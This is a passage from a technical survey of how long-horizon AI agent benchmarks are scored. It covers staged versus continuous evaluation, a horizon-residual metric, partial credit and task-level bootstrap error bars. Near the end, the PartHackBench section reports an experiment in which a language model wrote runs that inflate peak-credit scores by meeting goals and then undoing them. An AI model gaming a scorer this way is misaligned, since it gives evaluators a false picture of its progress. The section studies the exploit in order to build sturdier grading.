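*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence because it tests the stages both separately and in sequence. It uses 98 milestones from the history of seven open-source projects in five programming languages. A milestone is a group of related changes, such as moving a project to a new version of a database library, and changes 27 files on average. In the independent setting, the agent starts each milestone from the correct code for that point in the project. In the continuous setting, the agent carries its own code and conversation from one milestone to the next, and each milestone becomes available once the agent has submitted those it depends on.

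Leading agents scored over 80% in the independent setting, but the best score in the continuous setting was 38%. On the scikit-learn project, Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped from 93.2% in the independent setting to 21.1% in the continuous one. The table shows some of the continuous results.

| Model and agent software | Score | Milestones passed in full |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, OpenHands | 38.0% | 8.5% |
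| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 36.3% | 11.6% |
| GPT 5.3-Codex, Codex CLI | 28.9% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini CLI | 24.3% | 13.4% |

The score is not a probability of success. It combines recall, the share of required tests that the agent made pass, with precision, which falls when the agent breaks tests that used to pass:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{fixed} + 1}{\text{fixed} + \text{broken} + 1}, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

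An average milestone has 17 tests to fix and 6,218 to keep working. An agent that fixes all 17 but breaks 100 of the others has perfect recall, a precision of 15% and a score of 26%. Gemini 3 Pro can therefore pass the most milestones in full and still have a middling score.

More chances to fail cannot explain the drop from 80% to 38%, because the score is an average over milestones and doing badly on one does not by itself lower the score on another. If the milestones did not affect one another, the average would be about the same in both settings, however many there were. Later milestones do not seem to be much harder in themselves, because scores in the independent setting accumulated at an almost steady rate through each project, while scores in the continuous setting levelled off.

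Something in the continuous setting made the work harder, but part of the difference in scores may come from how the benchmark was built. Reviewers had a strong agent attempt each milestone separately, looked at the tests it failed, and added missing details to the instructions. After several iterations, leading models typically scored 80% to 90% on independent runs, so a high independent score was partly a design target. The revisions probably had a modest effect, since the first round moved scores by about 5 points and the second by at most 2. The reviewers also replayed each full project to find gaps in the instructions that appear only when the milestones are done in sequence.

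The way failures are counted may have a larger effect. If the list of tests to keep working comes from the developers' code, a test that the agent broke in the third milestone will count against it again in every later milestone, so even faultless later work could score badly. This would help explain why recall kept growing steadily through the projects while precision levelled off. Deng and colleagues take the pattern to mean that agents can still add features but cannot stop old functions from breaking, which may also be true.

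SWE-Milestone also traced regressions, tests that went from passing to failing, under Claude Opus 4.6. As projects went on, a growing share of failures were inherited from earlier milestones or came from tests that could no longer run. A language model attributed about 57% of the regressions to faulty logic in the right place, and the rest to missing parts or unnecessary changes. In ChainSWE the most common fault was changing too little, though the two studies classify errors differently.

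### From stage rates to the horizon residual

SWE-Milestone compares average scores and does not predict how often an agent would complete a whole project. Multiplying the milestone scores would not give that prediction, because an agent could score 80% on every milestone without fully passing any of them.

Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose a comparison that does make a prediction. The evaluator divides a task into stages, each with a condition that decides whether the agent has passed. For each stage, the evaluator prepares a starting state in which all the earlier stages are complete, and runs the agent from there many times. Let $q_i$ be the agent's success rate on stage $i$ from that state. If the task needs every stage, the predicted rate of full-task success is the product

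$$P_{\text{expected}} = q_1 \times q_2 \times \cdots \times q_n.$$

The evaluator then lets the same agent attempt the whole task without resets and records its success rate, $P_{\text{observed}}$. The horizon residual is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two:

$$\Gamma_H = \ln \frac{P_{\text{expected}}}{P_{\text{observed}}}.$$

In Peng and colleagues' example, an agent must make four repairs and succeeds on each 80% of the time when it starts from a correct state. The predicted rate of completing all four is $0.8^4$, or 41%. If the agent completes all four only 10% of the time, the residual is $\ln(0.41/0.10)$, about 1.41, so it succeeds about a quarter as often as predicted. A residual of zero means the stages account for the result, and a negative residual means the agent did better than predicted.

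The logarithm lets the evaluator split the shortfall between stages. Let $r_i$ be the success rate on stage $i$ in the full rollouts, counting only those that passed every earlier stage. The observed rate is the product of these rates, so

$$\Gamma_H = \ln\frac{q_1}{r_1} + \ln\frac{q_2}{r_2} + \cdots + \ln\frac{q_n}{r_n}.$$

Peng and colleagues suppose that the four terms are 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1. The other columns below follow from those terms.

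| Repair | Success from a correct start | Success in the full rollout | Term | Rollouts still on track, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 65% | 0.2 | 655 |
| 2 | 80% | 49% | 0.5 | 318 |
| 3 | 80% | 44% | 0.6 | 140 |
| 4 | 80% | 72% | 0.1 | 101 |

The third repair has the largest term, so an evaluator would investigate it first. But the cause could be a flaw from the first repair that did no harm until the third.

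Peng and colleagues are not suspicious enough of the first row. Nothing has happened before the first repair, so the agent should do equally well on it in both settings. A term of 0.2 there would be due to chance or to some other difference between the settings, perhaps that the agent sees one goal in the separate test and all four in the full task. The first stage can therefore serve as a check on the comparison, as the first bug does in ChainSWE.

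### How many runs it takes

Peng and colleagues give an approximate formula for the uncertainty. With $m_i$ separate trials of stage $i$ and $m_0$ full rollouts, the variance of the estimated residual is roughly

$$\sum_i \frac{1 - q_i}{m_i q_i} + \frac{1 - P_{\text{observed}}}{m_0 P_{\text{observed}}}.$$

In the four-repair example, 100 trials of each stage contribute 0.01 to the residual's variance, and 100 full rollouts contribute 0.09. The 95% interval for the residual runs from about 0.8 to 2.0, so the agent succeeds between half and an eighth as often as predicted. With 20 trials of each stage and 20 full rollouts, the interval would start barely above zero. The chance that all 20 rollouts failed, leaving the residual undefined, would be 12%.

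Most of the uncertainty comes from the full rollouts, which are also the most expensive runs. SWE-Milestone averages 14 milestones per project. An agent that passed 80% of them in full from a correct start would be expected to complete 4% of projects, and one pass through the whole benchmark costs about \$500 with a leading model. A hundred passes would cost \$50,000 and might produce a few complete projects. The residual is more practical to estimate for chains of three or four stages.

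The formula treats all trials as independent. Stages from one task usually share its difficulty, so Peng and colleagues recommend resampling whole tasks to estimate the uncertainty.

When tasks differ in difficulty, averaging the stage rates across tasks before multiplying them can also make the prediction itself wrong. For the easy and hard tasks described earlier, this method predicts 13% completion. The correct method multiplies the rates within each task and then averages the results, which predicts 33%. If the agent actually completed 13% of its attempts, the correct method would give a residual of 0.94, while the wrong one would give zero and hide the loss of more than half the expected successes.

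### Where a positive residual can come from

Failed stages cannot cause a positive residual on a fixed path. Both $q_i$ and $r_i$ are defined for an agent that has passed every earlier stage, so a rollout that fails the second stage is not counted in the figures for the third. Errors in the three-step chain from the first section lowered partial credit but not full-task success, so its residual is zero.

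The residual therefore misses the most familiar kind of error contamination. ChainSWE's success rates for whole chains are 20% from correct starts and 17% from the agent's own code, which gives a residual of only 0.16, even though the gap on individual bugs is much wider. Peng and colleagues list failure to recover from an early mistake as one possible reason for a shortfall, but this can be right only if the mistake got past the check.

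Such mistakes may be common. If a quarter of the solutions that pass each stage contain a hidden flaw, and the flaw cuts success on the next stage from 80% to 20%, success on every stage after the first falls to 65%. Over four stages, the agent completes 22% of tasks instead of 41%, a residual of 0.62, even though it starts each new stage only after passing the previous one. Peng and colleagues cite an audit in which a reviewing agent disagreed with the tests on 32.4% of results when the tests came from the projects' own code changes, compared with 1.4% when people had written them for the benchmark. The reviewer could have been wrong in some of those cases, but the difference suggests that passing a project's own tests is a poor guarantee that the code is sound enough for the next stage.

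Accumulated history is another possible cause. A long transcript can distract a model even if every stage in it went well, and earlier wrong answers can make new ones more likely. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) separates the number of steps a task needs from the amount of text a model can read at once, since software can carry an agent through a long task by summarising as it goes. An evaluator can test for this by repeating the full task with the history kept, compressed or cleared while leaving the code alone.

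Without such an experiment, the evidence is hard to interpret. Peng and colleagues report that on the SWE-Marathon benchmark, none of the 71 rollouts that compressed their history partway through passed, compared with 8.9% of the others. At that rate, about six of the 71 should have passed, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But a rollout that is already failing tends to run longer and is more likely to need compression, so compression may not have caused the failures.

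The budget may also be a cause. An agent that gets an hour for each of four separate stages has four hours in total and a fresh start at each stage. If the full task has a two-hour limit, the agent may run out of time. Peng and colleagues ask evaluators to report costs for both settings and, where possible, to match the budget both stage by stage and in total.

### Resets that change the task

The agent might never reach a starting state taken from the developers' code. Suppose there are two valid ways to store dates, and the agent passes the next stage 90% of the time when it starts from the developers' choice. In full rollouts, it chooses the other way half the time and then passes 60% of the time. Its pass rate is therefore 90% when the stage is tested separately and 75% in full rollouts, which gives a residual of 0.18 even though neither choice was a mistake. In BOBA, models did only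 about 1 point worse from their own correct code than from the developers', so the effect may often be small. It could be larger where stages allow more design choices.

Peng and colleagues say evaluators can limit the task to one standard path, build later starting states from the agent's own valid solutions, or simulate how the agent moves between possible states. The second option is close to what BOBA did with code that had passed its tests.

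A reset can also give the agent information it would otherwise have to find. If the first stage is to find a bug and the second is to repair it, starting at the second stage shows the agent where the bug is. Naming the goal of each stage also does part of the agent's planning. SWE-Milestone largely avoids this planning difference because the agent gets a written specification for each milestone in both settings, but the correct code provided at a reset still shows how the developers solved earlier milestones. Peng and colleagues suggest running versions with and without the stage goals, which would show how much of the residual comes from planning.

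Recovery lowers the residual. Using the product assumes that one failed stage ends the attempt, but an agent working through a whole task may find an earlier failure and repair it. If this happens for half of all failures in the four-repair task, each repair ends up correct 90% of the time, the agent completes 66% of tasks, and the residual is −0.47. That would cancel most of the 0.62 from the hidden flaws. A residual near zero can therefore mean either that nothing is wrong or that harm and recovery cancel out. Where agents can go back, the evaluator needs a model of how they move between states instead of a product.

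### What a fair comparison needs

Most of these problems are easier to prevent than to correct. The table lists the main conditions that Peng and colleagues set and the distortion each is meant to prevent.

| Condition | Distortion if it is missing |
|---|---|
| The same model, prompt, tools and memory in both settings | The residual includes a difference between two systems |
| Stages that end with a checkable result, not after a set number of turns | A "passed" stage may leave nothing usable for the next |
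| A published starting state, visible history and set of instructions for each stage | Readers cannot tell how much the reset helped |
| Budgets matched by stage and in total, or the difference reported | A shortage of time looks like a failure of skill |
| A prediction fixed before the full rollouts | The evaluator can choose the baseline after seeing the result |
| Several reasonable ways of dividing the task | The result may depend on one arbitrary division |

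The last condition can reverse a conclusion, because two defensible sets of starting states could produce residuals with opposite signs. In that case, Peng and colleagues say, evaluators should report the range and draw no conclusion about direction.

They also want benchmarks to vary the number of stages separately from how deeply the stages depend on one another. A hundred independent renamings are a lot of work, but none depends on another. Changing a database's structure, then its storage code, then the interface, then the program that uses it takes only four stages, each of which builds on the last. If an agent passes individual stages equally often in both kinds of task but has a larger residual on the dependent kind, dependence explains the difference better than length does.

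None of the studies that Peng and colleagues reviewed meets all their conditions. ChainSWE and SWE-Milestone tested stages separately and in sequence, but neither recorded a prediction for the whole task in advance. The running-total experiment manipulated the history directly, but in an artificial task. Until a study combines these steps, a drop from 80% to 38% can show that continuous work is harder for an agent, but not how much of the difficulty comes from its code, its history or the design of the reset.

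## OSWorld 2.0 and Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench: partial credit when steps depend on one another

Most agent benchmarks with long tasks neither reset the agent nor model how steps depend on one another. They check many conditions for each task and report the share that the agent met. This partial score shows progress that a pass/fail score hides. But if each step depends on the one before, the score mostly reflects where the agent first got stuck, and it is much less precise than the number of conditions suggests.

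### From pass/fail to checkpoints

In this section, a checkpoint is a condition that graders check to give partial credit, not a saved state from which an agent can start.

Qin, Yin and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, show that a pass/fail score does not measure how close a failed run came to finishing the task. Three runs of the same sales-analysis task all failed the official test, although their logs showed three, five and nine of the nine requirements met.

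Two benchmarks from 2024 divided tasks into parts. TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm, gave agents points for intermediate checkpoints. Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, split them into subtasks. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) notes that Cybench used the subtasks to guide agents as well as to evaluate them in more detail. In the newer benchmarks below, the agent gets only the overall goal.

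### OSWorld 2.0

OSWorld 2.0 tests agents that operate a desktop computer. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent files an expense claim. It has to read the policy, match receipts in an email account to bank charges, find the employee's details in an old report, and react to an email that arrives while it works.

The first OSWorld used pass/fail scores. *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) describes these as too coarse for long tasks, because an agent that misses one last check gets the same zero as an agent that did nothing. Tasks now have an average of 27.25 checkpoints. Graders compare them all with the computer's final state, in no fixed order, so agents can reach the same result by different routes.

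Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the results, describes the two scores. If $c_k$ is 1 when checkpoint $k$ is met and 0 otherwise, and $w_k$ is its weight, the scores for one task are

$$\text{partial} = \frac{\sum_k w_k c_k}{\sum_k w_k}, \qquad \text{full} = \prod_k c_k.$$

The benchmark reports the average of each over all tasks. The last column below shows the average partial score on tasks the agent did not finish, calculated from those two averages.

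| Agent | Full | Partial | Partial, unfinished tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| Simular Sai | 28.3% | 73.0% | 62% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | 51% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | 62% |

XLANG Lab ran the first three agents. The other results were reported by the agents' developers and collected in a tracker by Steel.dev, which warns that the task versions and graders differ. For example, Anthropic changed some tasks and grading for its Fable 5.1 run. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, which the tracker lists as a partial score on the tasks that run offline.

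The two scores can rank agents differently. GPT-5.5 finishes fewer tasks than Claude Opus 4.7 but has a slightly higher partial score, because it gets further on the tasks it does not finish. A company that can use half-finished work might prefer GPT-5.5, while one that needs a submitted claim would prefer Opus.

The gap between partial and full scores would be far larger if the checkpoints were independent. An agent with a 54.8% chance of meeting each of 27 independent checkpoints would complete fewer than one task in ten million, whereas Opus 4.8 completes one in five. The checkpoints it meets are heavily concentrated in certain tasks, partly because some tasks are easier for it and partly because checkpoints within a task succeed or fail together. The average scores don't show how much each cause contributes.

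Checkpoints can depend on one another even when they are checked against the final state in any order. An agent that overlooks one receipt might enter a wrong amount, attach the wrong documents and claim a wrong total, missing three checkpoints through one mistake. Agents seldom repair such mistakes. XLANG Lab found that recovery and repair made up less than 7% of their activity. In a purchasing task, an agent often failed to fully revise an early decision in response to later messages.

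A step the agent tried and failed also counts the same in the partial score as one it never reached. XLANG Lab separates the two in another analysis, which covers ten kinds of difficulty, such as conflicting records or information that changes midway. For each difficulty, its reviewers label a run "handled", "blocked" or, if the agent never reached the difficulty, failed for an unrelated reason or took a shortcut past it, "untested". A developer who wants to know whether an agent can resolve conflicting records should leave out the runs labeled "untested" for that difficulty.

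### Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that work through a command line. Its 46 tasks include repairing a robot-mapping program and reproducing published results. Runs lasted 89 minutes on average, with a time limit of 90 minutes.

At the end of a run, a grading program gives each subtask $k$ a score $r_k$ between 0 and 1. Some subtasks are pass/fail. Others give a share, such as the proportion of game levels won, or a score that falls as a reproduced figure gets further from the original. The reward for the task is the weighted average

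$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k r_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

The weights are equal by default, but the designers give the final goal more weight where they think it necessary. A run counts as a success if $R$ is at least 0.95, and as a strict success if $R = 1$. The best of 17 models, Grok 4.5, succeeded on 28.3% of tasks, strictly succeeded on 19.6%, and had a mean reward of 0.51.

Ten of the models had no strict successes, so a pass/fail score would have left them tied at zero. Of the 782 runs, 50 succeeded, 241 scored below 0.05, and the remaining 491 made some progress.

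Ninety runs scored between 0.75 and 0.95. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that many runs fail at the last few steps or checks, but the weighted average alone cannot establish that. A run can score 0.9 by missing a late subtask, by missing an early one that no other subtask depended on, or by earning 90% of the credit on every subtask.

The second version has 77 tasks and a three-hour limit. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 15 models. GPT-6 Astra did best, with a mean reward of 0.69, a 48.1% success rate and a 42.9% strict success rate. GPT-5.6 Sol came second, with a mean reward of 0.67 and a 41.6% success rate.

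Better models only partly explain the higher scores. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 7 of 46 tasks in the first version and 14 of 47 in the second, which kept all 46 tasks and added one. The second version gave agents twice as long, and its designers had corrected faults in the tasks and the grading. It also has a form of rescue, in which the run continues if an agent says it has finished but its work fails the grading program's check.

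In thirty of the new tasks, the agent must write a program that reproduces another program's behaviour from examples. On these, models averaged 0.221 under pass/fail scoring and 0.653 on a six-stage scale of progress. Li and colleagues conclude that pass/fail scoring discards a lot of real progress. That is probably right, but the gap also depends on how easy the designers made the first stages, because adding an easy stage would raise the partial scores even if the agents did nothing differently.

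### Ordered checkpoints and the first failure

The effect of dependence is clearest in DeepRed, a benchmark by Al-Kaswan and colleagues, because its checkpoints follow one path. An agent attacks a simulated computer in ten hacking challenges. It might have to find a hidden service, recover a password, log in, and gain full control. The researchers took the checkpoints from published solutions. One language model summarises the log of each run, and another marks which checkpoints the agent passed. The score is the percentage of checkpoints passed.

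Suppose a challenge has ten checkpoints, each of which depends on the one before. An agent passes the first two and gets stuck on the third, so it scores 20%. Only one of its eight zeros is for a failed attempt. The other seven are for steps it never tried and might have been good at. Like EvoArena's chain score, the total depends only on how many steps come before the first failure.

The best of the ten models that Al-Kaswan and colleagues tested, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, scored 35%. An agent can score this low even if it could do most of the steps, because failing one step blocks the later ones. For example, an agent with an 80% chance of passing each of ten ordered steps would score 36% on average and complete 11% of challenges. The real steps probably get harder towards the end, since no agent reached the final goal of any challenge in preliminary tests.

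The score also depends on where the hard steps are. Suppose an agent has only a 10% chance of passing one of the ten steps and an 80% chance of passing each of the others.

| Position of the hard step | Expected partial score | Full-task success |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| Fifth | 25.1% | 1.3% |
| Last | 34.8% | 1.3% |

The agent has the same skills in every row, so its partial scores will be much lower on a benchmark whose challenges begin with an unusual discovery than on one whose challenges end with it.

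Early steps affect the partial score more than later ones, even when all checkpoints have equal weight. If the agent passes every step 80% of the time, raising its success rate on the first step to 90% adds 4.5 percentage points to its expected score. The same improvement on the tenth step adds 0.13 points, because the agent seldom gets that far. A developer who trains an agent to raise its partial score would therefore gain most by improving the early steps, although either improvement raises full-task success by the same amount, from 10.7% to 12.1%.

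Designers can reduce this imbalance by giving later checkpoints more weight, but they can't reverse it. If the steps are equally hard, an early step is worth at least as much as a later one under any weighting, because every later point depends on it. The two are worth the same only when all the weight is on the last checkpoint, which makes the score full-task success again.

Alternatively, a scorer can leave out untried steps, as the OECD did with separate PISA items that a pupil never saw, and divide the number of steps passed by the number tried. Over 100 challenges, the agent with an 80% chance at each step would try about 446 steps and pass 357, which gives the correct 80%. This method has its own bias when challenges differ in difficulty, because agents reach the late steps mostly in the easy ones. Restarting the agent from a correct state, as in ChainSWE, would help show how well it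 handles the steps it rarely reaches.

### Error bars for dependent checkpoints

A published score needs a margin of error if readers want to know how an agent would do on other tasks of the same kind. The usual 95% margin for a share $p$ of $N$ independent trials is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

Evaluators should not use the number of checkpoints as $N$, because checkpoints in the same task tend to succeed or fail together. In an extreme example, an agent attempts ten tasks of ten checkpoints each. It meets every checkpoint in five tasks and none in the other five. Its score is 50%, and the formula with $N = 100$ gives a margin of about 10 points. But only ten of the outcomes were independent, one per task, and with $N = 10$ the margin is 31 points.

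Real tasks fall between complete dependence and independence, and evaluators usually don't know how strongly their checkpoints are linked. They can avoid the problem by resampling whole tasks, a form of the method known as the bootstrap:

1. Calculate the agent's score on each task, using all its checkpoints.
2. Draw the same number of tasks at random from the list, putting each one back after drawing it. Some tasks will appear twice or more, and others will not appear.
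3. Average the scores of the drawn tasks.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

In the ten-task example, resampling whole tasks gives a range from 20% to 80%. Resampling the 100 checkpoints separately would give 40% to 60%. Resampling whole tasks works because it keeps each task's checkpoints together, which preserves any links between them. The evaluator does not have to measure those links or know what causes them.

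The published averages for OSWorld 2.0 show that the difference matters. Its 108 tasks have about 2,940 checkpoints. If these were independent and equally weighted, the margin of error around Opus 4.8's partial score of 54.8% would be 1.8 points. But Opus 4.8 scored 100% on about a fifth of the tasks and averaged 43% on the rest. Even if it had scored exactly 43% on every unfinished task, the margin would be 4.3 points. If its score on each unfinished task had been close to either 0% or 100%, the margin would be about 9.4 points. The effective number of checkpoints is therefore between about 110 and 500.

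The same caution applies to *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026), which divides more than 300 desktop tasks into over 2,800 subgoals. Dong describes the subgoals as sequentially dependent, so the number of tasks is a safer basis for error bars than the number of subgoals.

To compare two agents, an evaluator should draw tasks and keep both agents' scores on each task paired, which removes the variation caused by some tasks being hard for every agent. GPT-6 Astra leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.02 in mean reward on the 77 tasks of the second terminal benchmark. With so few tasks, that lead would be distinguishable from chance only if the standard deviation of the difference between their scores on the same task were below about 0.09. The standard deviation is probably larger, since Astra was ahead by an average of 0.09 on the reconstruction tasks and behind by 0.03 on the others.

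Sometimes even separate tasks are not independent. *WindowsWorld* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used language models and human reviewers to create 181 office tasks for 16 invented professionals. Tasks for the same professional can share files, so one confusing spreadsheet could lower the scores on several tasks. Resampling professionals instead of tasks would account for this, although an uncertainty range based on only 16 professionals would be rough.

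Repeating each task several times doesn't solve the problem either. It shows how much an agent's results vary on these tasks, but not how much its score might differ on other tasks. Evaluators with repeated runs should average them within each task before resampling.

### Credit for progress that the agent later undid

An agent can meet a checkpoint and then undo its own work, for example by overwriting a correct file. Some scoring rules still give credit for that checkpoint. *PartHackBench* (Yang, Xie and Xiong, 2026) measured how much such rules can inflate a score when real progress stays the same.

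The researchers used a small simulated environment in which an agent creates, changes, deletes and restores records. Each task has three to five goal conditions. For each of 18 test tasks, they had an honest run that completed part of the task. A language model then tried to write a rival run that would score as high as possible under a given rule. A separate program accepted a pair only if both runs ended with the same conditions met and the same ones credited to the agent.

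Suppose the honest run meets two of three conditions. The rival run meets all three and then reverses one, so it also ends with two. If $P_t$ is the share of conditions met after action $t$, and the run ends after action $T$, two possible scores are

$$\text{peak credit} = \max_{t \le T} P_t, \qquad \text{final-state credit} = P_T.$$

Under peak credit, the honest run scores 0.67 and the rival scores 1, an inflation of 0.33. Under final-state credit, both score 0.67.

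The model produced a matching rival for 15 of the 18 tasks. Under peak credit, the rivals scored 0.252 higher on average (95% range 0.154 to 0.351, from resampling by task). Ten of the 15 gained at least 0.25, and the other five gained nothing.

Yang and colleagues also took 14 honest runs and reversed one piece of completed work in each. A good scoring rule should give the altered runs lower scores. The table includes two language-model judges, one of which wrote its own checklist from the task instructions.

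| Scoring rule | Average inflation | Reversals that lowered the score |
|---|---|---|
| Peak credit | 0.252 | 0 of 14 |
| Model judge | 0.022 | 10 of 14 |
| Model judge with its own checklist | 0.017 | 12 of 14 |
| Final-state credit | 0 | 14 of 14 |

The first and last rows of the reversal results follow from how the scores are defined. A later mistake can't lower a maximum the agent has already reached, and any loss of progress must lower a score based on the final state. Final-state credit also necessarily has zero inflation, because the researchers matched the runs on their final states.

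The informative result is that the model found a legal way to exploit peak credit in 10 of 18 tasks. The table's results for the judges are also informative, but they understate how far the judges' scores can be inflated, because the rivals in the table were written to exploit peak credit. When the model targeted the judges instead, average inflation rose to 0.069 for the first judge and 0.048 for the second. These results don't show how often agents undo their work when nobody has asked them to cheat.

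The problem affects any scoring rule that gives permanent credit for a checkpoint once it is passed. WindowsWorld's intermediate score could be vulnerable, because a model judges each checkpoint from the whole run. A separate score covers the final state. DeepRed's checkpoints are also judged from logs, but many of them are discoveries. An agent that has recovered a password still knows it after losing its connection, so permanent credit is reasonable for these checkpoints.

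OSWorld 2.0 and Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench avoid this kind of inflation by scoring the final state, but they give no credit for useful work that doesn't change that state. An agent that finds the right receipts but runs out of time before entering them may score no better than one that never looked for them. Yang and colleagues recommend that designers define which conditions must still hold at the end. Logs could then provide evidence for the other conditions.

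The second terminal benchmark also grades each run every 30 minutes, which can reveal progress that an agent later lost. Li and colleagues used these interim grades to study how quickly models solve tasks, counting a task as solved when its reward first reached 0.95. For each model, this count differed from the number of successes in the main results by at most one task. Agents therefore probably rarely ruined a nearly complete solution on these tasks, although the comparison does not show how often they lost smaller amounts of progress.
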